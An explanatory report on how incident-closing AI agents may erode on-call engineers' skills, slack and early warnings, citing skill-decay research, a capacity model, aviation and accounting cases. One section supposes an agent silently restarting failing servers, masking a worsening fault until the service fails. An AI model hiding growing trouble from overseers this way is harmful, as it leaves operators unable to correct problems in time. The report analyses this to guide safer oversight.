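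Occasional practice seems to help a good deal. Tatel found that in studies where people had a few chances to perform the skill during the gap, the monthly loss of accuracy was smaller by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is large compared with the average monthly loss of 0.08. There was no reliable effect on speed. Once the agent closes 108 of the on-call team's incidents, each engineer still gets some practice from handling two a year. But Tatel recorded only whether people had chances to practice, so we can't tell whether two a year is enough.

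Lost skill can also come back quickly. In 1906, a psychologist named Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself over 11 days. Other early studies that Tatel describes also found that people relearned a skill faster than they had first learned it. This is some help to a company that has a few weeks to prepare before it stops using an agent, but less to an engineer in the middle of an outage.

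These meta-analyses cover people who acquired a skill and then stopped using it, so they don't measure never-skilling in engineers who join a team after the agent is in place.

### Why operators may not notice

An engineer who hasn't touched a system for a year expects to be rusty. Macnamara and colleagues argue that people who work with an AI assistant don't get this warning, because they still do the task and give up only some of the thinking. A surgeon with an AI assistant may perform many successful operations, conclude that her skills are sharp, and never consider whether she could still choose the technique or navigate difficult anatomy without help.

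Trainees might be even less aware of what they lack. Macnamara and colleagues expect people who learn with a good assistant to improve quickly and outperform those who learn without one. If the assistant then became unavailable, they might do worse, because some of their improvement came from the assistant rather than their own skill. They could also think they understand the task more deeply than they do, or believe they have considered every possibility when they have considered only those the assistant offered.

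Macnamara and colleagues predict that AI will cause more skill decay than older automation because it takes over cognitive work, and cognitive skills fade faster. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data. When they wrote it, they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skills, but such studies now exist.

The argument about awareness fits engineers who pick up an investigation after an agent has explored the likely causes, because they still do the last part and see the incident resolved. It fits less well where the agent closes incidents on its own, because an engineer who has handled only two incidents all year can hardly fail to notice the lack of practice. Their manager might not notice, however, since the team's incidents are getting resolved as quickly as ever.

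### A model of how capacity could collapse

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how operators' loss of skill at handling surprises might become sudden and hard to reverse. A small, steady loss would be fairly easy to manage, because a company could watch for it and cut back on AI if it went too far.

The model treats adaptive capacity as a stock, z, that ranges from 0 to 1. People build it up through exploration, s, which includes diagnosing problems independently, testing alternatives and revising ideas. Capacity changes over time according to this equation:

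dz/dt = ηs·z^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

In the first part, exploration builds capacity at a rate set by η, and growth slows as z approaches its maximum of 1. The exponent γ sets how much existing capacity helps people build more. Battu assumes that γ is above 1, reasoning that a team with mentors, good diagnostic routines and plenty of background knowledge gets more out of an hour of exploration than a team that has lost them. In the second part, capacity decays at a rate set by ρ, and the decay is faster when people explore less.

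AI enters the model through its effect on exploration:

s = s0 − αa

Here s0 is how much people explore without AI, a is how intensively they use AI (from 0 to 1), and α is how much exploration the AI displaces.

Battu uses η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, s0 = 0.85 and α = 0.6. Capacity holds steady when growth equals decay, and dividing both sides of that equation by z gives 4s·z(1 − z) = 1 − s. Without AI, s is 0.85, so z(1 − z) must equal 0.15/3.4, or about 0.044, which makes z about 0.95 or 0.05.

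Capacity slightly above or below 0.95 returns to 0.95, so this is the high steady state. The value 0.05 is a threshold. A team's capacity rises towards the high state if it starts above 0.05, but falls towards zero if it starts below, because decay outpaces growth.

More AI use brings the two values closer together. z(1 − z) is at most 0.25, when z is 0.5, so once exploration drops below 0.5, growth can't match decay at any level of capacity, and the high state disappears. With these numbers, that happens when a passes about 0.58.

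| AI use (a) | Exploration (s) | High steady state | Threshold for recovery | Steady state if γ were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | none | none | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.25 | none | none | 0.25 |

A team that increased its AI use step by step would therefore lose about a quarter of its capacity going from no AI to a = 0.5, and eventually all the rest after going from 0.5 to 0.6.

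Capacity could take a long time to fall. At full AI use, it takes about five units of time to drop from 0.95 to 0.05 in the equation, and a unit has no set length in the model. If capacity halved every six and a half months when nobody explored at all, a figure borrowed from research on accuracy in movement skills, five units would be about four years. This is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a team could be past the tipping point for years before anyone could be sure of it.

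### Why removing the AI might not help

In Battu's model, a team whose capacity has fallen below a certain threshold won't recover even if it gives up AI completely. Economists call this hysteresis. It happens because growth depends on the capacity that people already have. When they have hardly any left, they learn so little from exploring that their capacity decays faster than it grows, even though they are exploring as much as they did before AI. They would need retraining or some other direct boost to get back above the threshold.

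With these numbers, however, a team that stops using AI recovers unless z has fallen below about 0.05, meaning it has lost roughly 95% of its original capacity. Most companies would presumably notice the decline before then.

Reducing AI use is riskier than stopping it entirely. At half use (a = 0.5), capacity keeps declining if it is already below a threshold of 0.29. A team whose capacity had fallen to 0.2 would recover if it stopped using AI, but would keep declining if it only cut its use to half. Recovery can also be slower than the loss. At full AI use, capacity falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in about four units of time, and it takes nearly six to climb back without AI.

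Battu also suggests why a loss of capacity might not show in everyday work. The model represents a team's current way of working as a valley in a landscape, and a better way as another valley beyond a ridge. A team with little capacity can work efficiently within its own valley, but it crosses ridges less often. The crossing rate is roughly proportional to exp(−κΔV/(Dz)), where z is the team's capacity, ΔV is the height of the ridge, and κ and D are constants.

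In the formula, large changes are much more sensitive to lost capacity than small ones. If κΔV/D is 1 for a small change in how the team works and 5 for a large one, a fall in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 makes the small change about 30% less frequent and the large one about 83% less frequent. The team might therefore show no sign of a problem when a surprise requires a small adjustment, but could fail when one requires a different approach altogether.

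People may also have too little reason to prevent the loss. Battu shows that if AI displaces exploration, and those who decide how much AI to use care less about future capacity than society does, they will use more than is best for society. An engineer who lets an agent handle a 3 a.m. alert gets the extra sleep, but the whole team ends up with a less experienced colleague.

### When AI adds to exploration

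These results all assume that α is positive. If α is negative, AI use increases exploration, which raises the high steady state and lowers the threshold for recovery. For example, a team that explores at 0.55 without AI settles at a capacity of 0.71. If an AI tool raised its exploration to 0.85, its capacity would rise to 0.95.

Battu thinks α depends on how people use the AI as well as on what it can do. An assistant that immediately supplies the answer tends to displace exploration, while one that offers competing hypotheses, or asks for the user's diagnosis first, can add to it. Similarly, nurses did better with an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation. The same tool may also help an expert search more widely but do a novice's thinking for them.

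The dispute about repetitive fixes is about the size of α. Suppose an agent that closes 90% of a team's incidents corresponds roughly to a = 0.9. At α = 0.6, the team is well past the tipping point. But if nearly all of those incidents were repetitive fixes that involved no exploration, α might be only 0.1, and capacity would settle at 0.91. The share of incidents an agent closes is therefore a poor measure of the danger unless you also know how much diagnosis the engineers used to do on those incidents.

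Battu states that the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not calibrated estimates. Nobody has measured η, ρ or α for a real team, so 0.58 isn't a safe limit on anyone's AI use.

The tipping point also depends on the assumption that γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1 and everything else stays the same, as in the last column of the table, capacity still falls as AI use rises, to 0.25 at full use, but it does not collapse suddenly. There is also no trap, because any team with some capacity left recovers once it stops using AI. The erosion argument can hold without the tipping point, but the loss would then be much easier to correct.

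Battu's case for a γ above 1 is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about how teams learn, not on measurement. It fits less well for an experienced engineer who has gone rusty, who can probably relearn quickly, much as Swift did with his typewriter. A team whose experienced engineers have all left is more likely to get stuck, because the newcomers would have nobody to learn from.

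## What happens to slack and early warnings when agents absorb the load?

The hypothetical on-call team could get worse at handling surprises even if every engineer could still diagnose an outage as well as before the agent arrived. Routine incidents took up engineers' time, but they also helped engineers notice that something was going wrong. When an agent absorbs those incidents, the company may decide it needs fewer engineers, and the ones who stay may find out about trouble later.

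### Does saved time stay free?

At best, the agent frees the hours engineers used to spend on routine incidents and lets them recover some of the sleep they lost. If they keep those hours uncommitted, the team has more slack than before.

Resilience engineers doubt that the slack agents create will last, because of the law of stretched systems. Cook and Rasmussen (2005), in *Going solid*, quote Hirschhorn's original wording, "every system always operates at its capacity", and his explanation that people stretch a system as soon as something improves it. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, illustrates the law with a review of military equipment in the Gulf War. Designers meant much of it to reduce fatigue and simplify tasks, but commanders used virtually every advance to ask people to do more, faster and in more complex ways.

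This "law" is a pattern researchers noticed in observational studies. It doesn't predict how much of a saving disappears or how soon, but recent studies of AI at work allow a rough check.

The most relevant study is *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026). Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of UC Berkeley studied an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025, observing work two days a week and conducting more than 40 interviews. The company offered AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more of the day, for example by sending prompts over lunch. Designers and product managers began writing code, which engineers then had to review and correct. People also absorbed work that "might previously have justified additional help or headcount".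 Ye said in a university interview that extra effort can gradually become the expected standard. The study covered only one company and had no comparison group.

Studies of clinicians, which have comparison groups, find a smaller effect. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe that drafts notes from a recording of the consultation. For every eight hours of scheduled patient time, adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation and 13.4 minutes less on health records overall than non-adopters. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week, and their work outside scheduled hours didn't change significantly. A clinician with 20 patient hours a week would save about 33 minutes a week on health records. If a visit lasts half an hour, the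 extra visits would use about 15 of those minutes, not counting the time to document them.

The extra visits may have happened without anyone ordering them. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) found that physicians who adopted AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco had 0.80 more visits a week, although the hospital had set no new productivity requirement. The hospital was also one of the five systems in the larger study, so the results aren't independent. In a smaller pilot, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians spent 15.9% less time on notes per appointment but saw no more patients than before.

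Other evidence contradicts a literal reading of the law. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 5,512 Korean workers. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by 3.8% on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was only 0.008. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. This leisure is a kind of slack, because someone who is idle at their desk can help with an incident.

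*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial, also found little sign of extra work. The researchers gave Microsoft's Copilot to half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Regular users spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, but their meeting time didn't change and they showed no sign of taking on new responsibilities. However, only about 12% of the median worker's close colleagues had the tool, so firms had little reason to reorganise jobs around it.

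Saved time probably stays free longest where managers can't see it or haven't yet planned around it. Suh and Oh expect that organisations will have to change workers' incentives to turn the saved time into output, which would use up the leisure. None of these studies covers agents that close incidents, but the time these agents save is unusually visible, because the software counts every incident it resolves and Microsoft advertises the hours saved.

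The people who decide on staffing may also see a larger saving than the people on call. Catchpoint's *SRE Report* (2026) asked reliability engineers and their managers about "toil", or manual, repetitive operational work. The survey had more than 400 respondents, according to LogicMonitor's *2026 Catchpoint SRE Report* (2026). Nearly half (49%) said AI had reduced toil, and managers were more likely to say so than engineers. Yet the median share of work spent on toil rose to 34%. The size of the rise is unclear because Catchpoint gives 20% for the year before, while APMdigest reports 30% from the 2025 edition. Catchpoint sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the conclusion that teams need more of it.

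### When every part of an organisation is full

Cook and Rasmussen use "going solid", a slang term from nuclear power, to describe what can happen when an organisation has no slack left. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but once water fills it, its behaviour changes suddenly and it becomes hard to control.

In one large American hospital, a patient couldn't leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive care bed, and the patient in that bed was well enough to move to a ward. But the ward bed belonged to a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him, so a late lift home could delay surgery. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

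Hospital units can absorb each other's delays when some have room, but when none do, a small event in one unit affects all the others, and accidents become more likely and harder to recover from. Cook and Rasmussen point out that running this full may still improve the hospital's finances, because it spreads fixed costs over more patients. They expected information technology to make hospitals safer only in part, because organisations that go a long time without an accident tend to drift closer to their limits.

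### Three engineers instead of six

After a good year with the agent, the company in the on-call example moves three of its six engineers to other projects. The remaining three each get more practice than they would in a team of six, because fewer people share the same incidents.

So far, the example has assumed that one engineer can handle any incident. Now suppose a surprise lasts 36 hours, about as long as the hospital staff in Wears and Webb's study took to understand their computer failure. It needs three people at a time: one to investigate, one to make changes, and one to deal with customers and other teams. Suppose also that each engineer is away 15% of the time for holidays, illness or travel, independently of the others.

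| | Six engineers, no agent | Six engineers, with agent | Three engineers, with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per engineer each year | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Surprises per engineer each year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance that fewer than three are available | 0.6% | 0.6% | 39% |
| Average hours each works if all are available | 18 | 18 | 36 |

In an incident that lasts a day and a half, six engineers can alternate in 12-hour shifts, but a team of three has to stay awake throughout or leave the incident short-handed, with nobody free if a second one begins. For most of the year, though, the smaller team seems to perform as well as the larger one.

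The agent might reduce the number of people an incident needs, since it can run several investigations at once, but its help is least certain in a surprise. If two engineers were enough, the team of three would be short-handed about 6% of the time, which is still ten times as often as a team of six that needs three people.

The company could also borrow engineers from other teams, if those teams have people to spare and the call goes out early enough. Woods, in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, cites a lesson from urban firefighting that a commander who asks for more crews only once the need is definite has asked too late. Commanders therefore hold some crews back and try to avoid "all hands" situations. A team of three can't hold anyone back, because every incident of this kind needs all of them from the first minute.

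Borrowing staff is hardest when many teams are in trouble at once. Woods points to the AWS outage of 20 October 2025, in which one breakdown took down critical services at many unrelated organisations. If every team has cut staff on the assumption that it can borrow from others, an outage like this will leave them all short at the same time.

Cutting the team from six people to three may still be the right choice if an outage costs little, because three salaries are a lot to pay for handling three surprises a year. But the fall in routine incidents is almost no evidence of how many people a rare, long incident needs.

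### How a controller hides a growing fault

An agent that copes well can also delay the first sign of trouble. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call it "decompensation" when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances cascade. At first, a controller compensates for a growing fault, so the readings people watch stay normal. Then the controller reaches its limit, and performance collapses.

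Bainbridge described the same danger in 1983. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes it causes, so that nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to detect unusual movements in what they control. She also wanted them to fail obviously, because she thought a machine whose performance declines gradually is harder to monitor than one that stops.

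Suppose a service runs on four servers and needs three of them at any moment. A software fault makes each server slowly run out of memory, so the agent restarts each one just before its memory fills up. A restart takes ten minutes, and the agent does one at a time. At first a server lasts a week between restarts, but the fault gets worse, and that interval halves every week.

| Week | Time until a server's memory fills | Restarts a day | Share of the time spent restarting | What customers notice |
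|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 0.6 | under 1% | Nothing |
| 4 | 10.5 hours | 9 | 6% | Nothing |
| 6 | 2.6 hours | 34 | 24% | Nothing |
| 8 | 39 minutes | 117 | 81% | Nothing |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 194 needed | 135% needed | The service fails |

Restarting all four servers takes 40 minutes. In week eight the agent has 49 minutes for each round of restarts, but in week nine it has 30. A manager watching the service's availability sees eight good weeks and then an outage. The engineers who take over have failing servers and no spare, and they know nothing about the previous two months.

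Engineers doing the restarts themselves would have raised the alarm much earlier. Nobody restarts servers 34 times a day without asking why, and most people would complain after a few bad nights. Their impatience provides a crude but working alarm that nobody has to design.

Ordinary scripts can hide faults too. Great Circle, an incident-management consultancy, describes automatic scaling software that works so well that engineers stop thinking about it. Then it starts so many new servers that they overwhelm the database, fail to come online and keep retrying. But a script usually repeats one action, so it is fairly easy to count how often it acts. An agent might restart servers for a month, then add memory, then limit the heaviest customer's traffic. Each fix would close a different incident, and the number of restarts would fall while the fault got worse.

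Aviation has a well-documented case of decompensation. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot kept the wings close to level by turning the control wheel further and further left. The captain, who was concentrating on the engine and the falling speed, then disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft rolled right and dived, and the crew regained control only at about 9,500 feet. Two people suffered serious injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the captain's failure to monitor his instruments and named his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

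The crew knew about the engine problem but missed how close the autopilot was to its limit, even though the turned control wheel was right in front of them.

Woods discusses a re-analysis of aviation accidents that found this was a wider problem. When one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour, it could put the aircraft into an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Difficulty managing the automation could also lead to "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

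### Why good adjustments look easy

Even when nothing fails, managers and others who watch from a distance tend to underestimate the work that keeps a system running. People who are good at adjusting make it look easy, which hides how difficult the demands were and what they had to trade off. Woods calls this the law of fluency. The people who do the work may also not mention it because it's normal to them.

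This can lead a company to cut a team it depends on. If an on-call team prevents outages by making constant adjustments to a fragile database every busy evening, its managers see a reliable database and an expensive team. Woods also argues that when such adjustments eventually fail, reviewers who never saw the underlying difficulty tend to blame human error.

An agent that fixes faults silently makes this worse in one respect. With a human team, a manager can ask the engineers how fragile the database is. Once the agent has taken over, the engineers may know no more than the manager does. Both see a low number of open incidents and may take it as evidence that the system is healthy and needs few people. However, the law of fluency describes skilled people, and none of these studies tested how far it applies to agents.

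### What an agent would have to report

The best reply to the worry that early warnings will be lost is that agents record their adjustments, which people mostly don't. If six engineers each restart the same server once, they may not notice a pattern, but an agent that did all six restarts would have logged the time of each. So a company could get earlier warnings from an agent's log than it got from its staff.

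This seems right in principle, but a log only warns operators if they read it and take it in. Bainbridge warned that operators can fill in a log without absorbing what it says, and they can presumably scroll past an agent's log just as easily. Microsoft's agent also handles far too many incidents for anyone to read about them all. In Catchpoint's survey, only 13% of respondents were very or extremely confident that they could monitor how reliably the AI in their systems behaves.

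To be useful as a warning, the agent's reports would have to include at least the following:

- how often it has intervened in each part of the system over weeks or months, counting all the different fixes for the same underlying trouble together
- what the readings would probably have been if it had done nothing
- which temporary changes are still in place
- which alerts went away without anyone finding the cause
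- how much more it could do before it runs out of options

The last item matters most and is the hardest to produce. Woods argues that the basic measure is how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current events have used up, and how the remainder compares with what the system will need next. This is easy to calculate for the four servers, because a restart takes ten minutes and a day has a fixed length. An autopilot's control over the wings also has a physical limit. But an agent that improvises has no fixed list of responses, so neither the agent nor its designers can say exactly how many it has left. The agent could instead report indirect signs, such as how many fixes it tried before one worked and whether that number is rising.

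A company would also have to decide when a report should interrupt someone. If the agent contacts an engineer about every third restart, it brings back much of the load it was meant to remove, and engineers will learn to ignore it. If it waits until it has run out of options, engineers will have an outage to deal with. A rising trend is a better trigger than any single incident. In the server example, the share of time spent on restarts doubles each week, from 6% in week four to 24% in week six. An engineer who saw that trend could work out that the service had two or three weeks left.

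The engineer would then need a few free days to find the fault. A team of three with other projects to finish would be tempted to let the agent keep restarting the servers, since customers haven't noticed anything.

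## What happened in work that was automated long ago?

Computers began taking over large parts of airline flying in the late 1970s, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has estimated that automation is in use for 90% of flight time. If handing everyday work to machines weakens operators, the effect should be visible in pilots by now. Researchers can test this safely by switching off the automation in a simulator and measuring how well pilots perform without it. Accounting offices and nuclear control rooms also provide some evidence. None of this older automation improvises the way an AI agent does, so the results don't necessarily apply to an on-call team.

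### Which flying skills survive

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They had spent 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which calculates the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

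The pilots could still fly well by hand. All 16 had trained thoroughly in flying by hand from the basic instruments, though only two still practised it even occasionally. During the arrival, they left their assigned course once in 48 attempts. They did worse in the missed approach, a busy phase in which the crew abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flying conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

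Navigation without the computer went much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots finished the exercise without a navigation error. Fifteen could tune the old radio beacons and 15 could fly to one, so they hadn't forgotten how to operate the equipment. They made most of their errors later, when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns crews about faulty instruments and introduced three faults. Pilots nearly always noticed something odd, but they often didn't follow it up. When one altimeter was faulty, five pilots never checked the working ones, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In the hardest case, a blocked sensor made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots slowed enough to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

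| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who practised the skill at least sometimes | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course during the arrival | 2 of 16 | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Holding assigned altitudes during the arrival | 2 of 16 | 5 of 48 attempts |
| Setting the final approach course | 0 of 16 | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the missed approach point | 0 of 16 | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the right heading after a missed approach | 0 of 16 | 6 of 16 pilots |
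| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 pilots |
| Holding a heading with a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pattern fits the research on skill decay, in which performance generally declined more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. But Casner and colleagues didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so we can't tell how much skill they had lost. Some of the tasks may simply be harder than others. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three faults than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. But with so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a benefit from practice.

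### Recent practice and long experience

A better way to test the effect of practice is to compare pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who rarely do. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues did this with 57 Airbus pilots from a large European airline in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*. The airline randomly scheduled nearly all of them to take part, which matters because pilots who volunteer for such a test are probably more confident than those who don't.

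Twenty-seven long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers each flew an early-morning approach to Munich in which the autopilot failed and they had to land by hand. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours each and had averaged 16.6 landings in the same period.

Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licences, compared with two of the 30 first officers. The captains' typical deviation from the ideal path was also more than twice as large. They had over four times as much flying experience as the first officers, but it didn't make up for their lack of recent practice.

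However, the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. In their last two simulator sessions they had worked mainly on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) partly addresses this problem by splitting 126 randomly selected pilots into four groups, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots flew less precisely. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total experience or time since flight school.

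This is good evidence for Bainbridge's claim that experienced operators can lose skill by monitoring. However, it concerns physical skill, which matters little in on-call work. The study by Casner and colleagues covers skills closer to an engineer's, but it wasn't designed to compare pilots with more and less practice. Nobody seems to have compared how well operators diagnose unfamiliar faults after different amounts of recent practice at diagnosis.

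Pilots may not realise how rusty their manual flying is. For *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and they performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, the pilots in Gillen's research rated themselves more highly than their flying justified.

Flight-data monitoring can discourage even pilots who want to practise flying manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes pilots who avoid hand-flying on real flights because they don't want to trigger alerts in the monitoring software. At one large airline, 30% of pilots used the rudder excessively and repeatedly after disconnecting the autopilot on approach. An engineer whose manager tracks how fast incidents are resolved has a similar reason to leave incidents to the agent.

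### Where freed attention goes

People who favour automation often say it lets operators think about the bigger picture. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, tested this claim on 18 Boeing 747-400 pilots flying a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots chose between two levels of automation. At the higher level, the computer planned and flew the descent, while at the lower level pilots decided when to descend and entered each altitude and speed.

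Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly (for example, planning ahead), or something unrelated, such as dinner. The pilots gave 144 answers.

| Situation when asked | Answers | Task at hand | Wider flight | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less automation | 24 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| More automation | 120 | 27% | 56% | 18% |
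| Missing the altitude or speed target | 28 | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 116 | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation's controls | 43 | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off | 101 | 24% | 52% | 25% |

The first two rows support the optimists. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the flight as a whole, and their minds wandered about as often as before. Success made their minds wander, whichever level of automation they had chosen. Casner and Schooler conclude that fixing the faults in current automation might lead to more thoughts unrelated to the flight.

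The figures for less automation come from only 24 answers, and pilots may have chosen that level when the flight was already going differently. Pilots who know researchers are watching might also hide how much they daydream. In another study by the same two researchers, described by UC Santa Barbara, uninterrupted pilots reported unrelated thoughts up to half the time and often missed flight events as a result.

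Pilots whose attention wanders while the computer flies may lose some of their skill. In the study of 16 pilots, those who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when their airspeed readings failed (0.76). One explanation is that pilots keep their skills by following what the computer is doing, even when they aren't doing the work. Another is that some pilots are just less attentive, with or without automation. We can't tell from this study which is right. If the first is, operators might be able to keep their skills by following along, which takes less time than doing the work.

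An on-call engineer has a harder time following along than a pilot, who has to stay in the cockpit, where the flight is at least the most obvious thing to think about. When an agent resolves an incident at 3 a.m., the engineer is asleep, and during the day they're probably working on another project.

### When crews have to manage the automation

The simulator studies mostly removed automation neatly, one part at a time. In real emergencies it often keeps working, but does the wrong thing. Rayo and colleagues (2025) carried out the re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents that Woods draws on, tracing how the automation's behaviour helped or hindered the crew as events unfolded. Beyond the problem of one automated system hiding another's misbehaviour, Woods lists several findings about how automation made matters worse:

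- It could counteract or overrule what crews did to recover.
- Systems that were supposed to protect against failures could themselves fail. Missed warnings delayed the diagnosis, and false ones prompted the wrong action.
- Faults could spread between connected systems, and a backup could turn out to share a weakness with the system it was backing up.
- Crews couldn't always tell which system had authority over what, or see that this had changed.

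Yet these crews were also central to resolving the trouble, mainly by reconfiguring the automation. That requires understanding how the automated systems depend on each other, which crews wouldn't learn from practising hand-flying. The finding gives some support to the Google engineers who would rather have people design an agent's limits than keep up their manual skills. During an outage, someone may have to decide whether to stop the agent, take away one of its permissions, or switch off the automatic scaling it keeps triggering.

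*Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events* (Perez Gago and Hansman, 2026) examined failures between 2000 and 2024. Crews' responses had improved for relatively simple aircraft systems, but gaps remained for highly complex ones. Subtle or delayed signs and unexpected dependencies made it hard for crews to understand what was happening and what would come next. An online service that an agent has been quietly adjusting for months is likely to have many such signs and dependencies.

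Studies of incidents can show how automation causes difficulty, but not how often, because they leave out the flights on which automation prevented trouble. Rayo and colleagues also didn't measure whether these crews were less skilled than earlier ones.

### Accountants who lost their software

Companies rarely remove automation that works, so they seldom learn what their staff can still do without it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes an exception at a Finnish IT services company with almost 1,000 employees.

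For over a decade, accountants at a company in Finland had used a specialised program to track the falling value of fixed assets, such as equipment. This is complicated in Finland because the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return. The program calculated both and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left most of these calculations to people with spreadsheets.

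Before the switch, the accountants couldn't say which features the new system needed, because they didn't know everything the old one did. Those planning the change left out what they took to be a "luxury feature". Only about a year later, when the balance sheet didn't add up, did the accountants discover that this feature had allocated certain depreciation differences to individual assets.

One accountant had done this work by hand before the program was introduced but had since forgotten how, which is called skill decay. Another had started after the program was in place and had never learned to do the work, which is called never-skilling. Neither had noticed that they lacked the skill while the program was running, because it was reliable and the tax office never complained.

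The program had a built-in guide to the logic behind its procedures, but the accountants rarely opened it. They also got little out of training seminars on changes in tax law, since they expected the software to handle those changes. Engineers may likewise fail to learn from an agent's explanations, however clear, because people have little reason to read about work that is already getting done.

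The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax forms into spreadsheets and reverse-engineered its logic. They wrote manuals, took courses, and paid the program's maker to help with the hardest cases. Their manager hated the decision to drop the software, but thought the staff now understood their work better. An on-call team that had to relearn its work might not have a record of correct answers.

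The evidence is thin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 18 interviews with 16 people, but only three of them had worked with both systems. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Some of the disruption would have happened even without any loss of skill, because the new system did less and left the accountants more work.

Earlier research on office automation is also mixed. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite studies in which auditors who had long used decision aids ended up knowing less, but also a study of business-planning software that found no loss of skill. Another researcher suggests that employees lose knowledge of the task but gain knowledge of the software. That may be a good exchange as long as the company keeps the software. But when the Finnish company dropped its program, knowing how to operate it became of little use, and something similar could happen to engineers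 whose company switches to a different agent.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between automation and no automation, but a company can also choose how much an agent does. The agent could collect the relevant logs, name the likely cause, recommend a fix, or carry out the fix itself. These options differ in what researchers call the degree of automation, which rises as a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage.

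Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by how much was automated and by how well people performed, counting results as tied if they didn't differ significantly. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is positive if performance tended to improve with more automation and negative if it tended to get worse, and averaged the correlations across experiments.

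| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped people while it worked and hurt them when it broke down. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. The effect seemed strongest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In six experiments that covered this change, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

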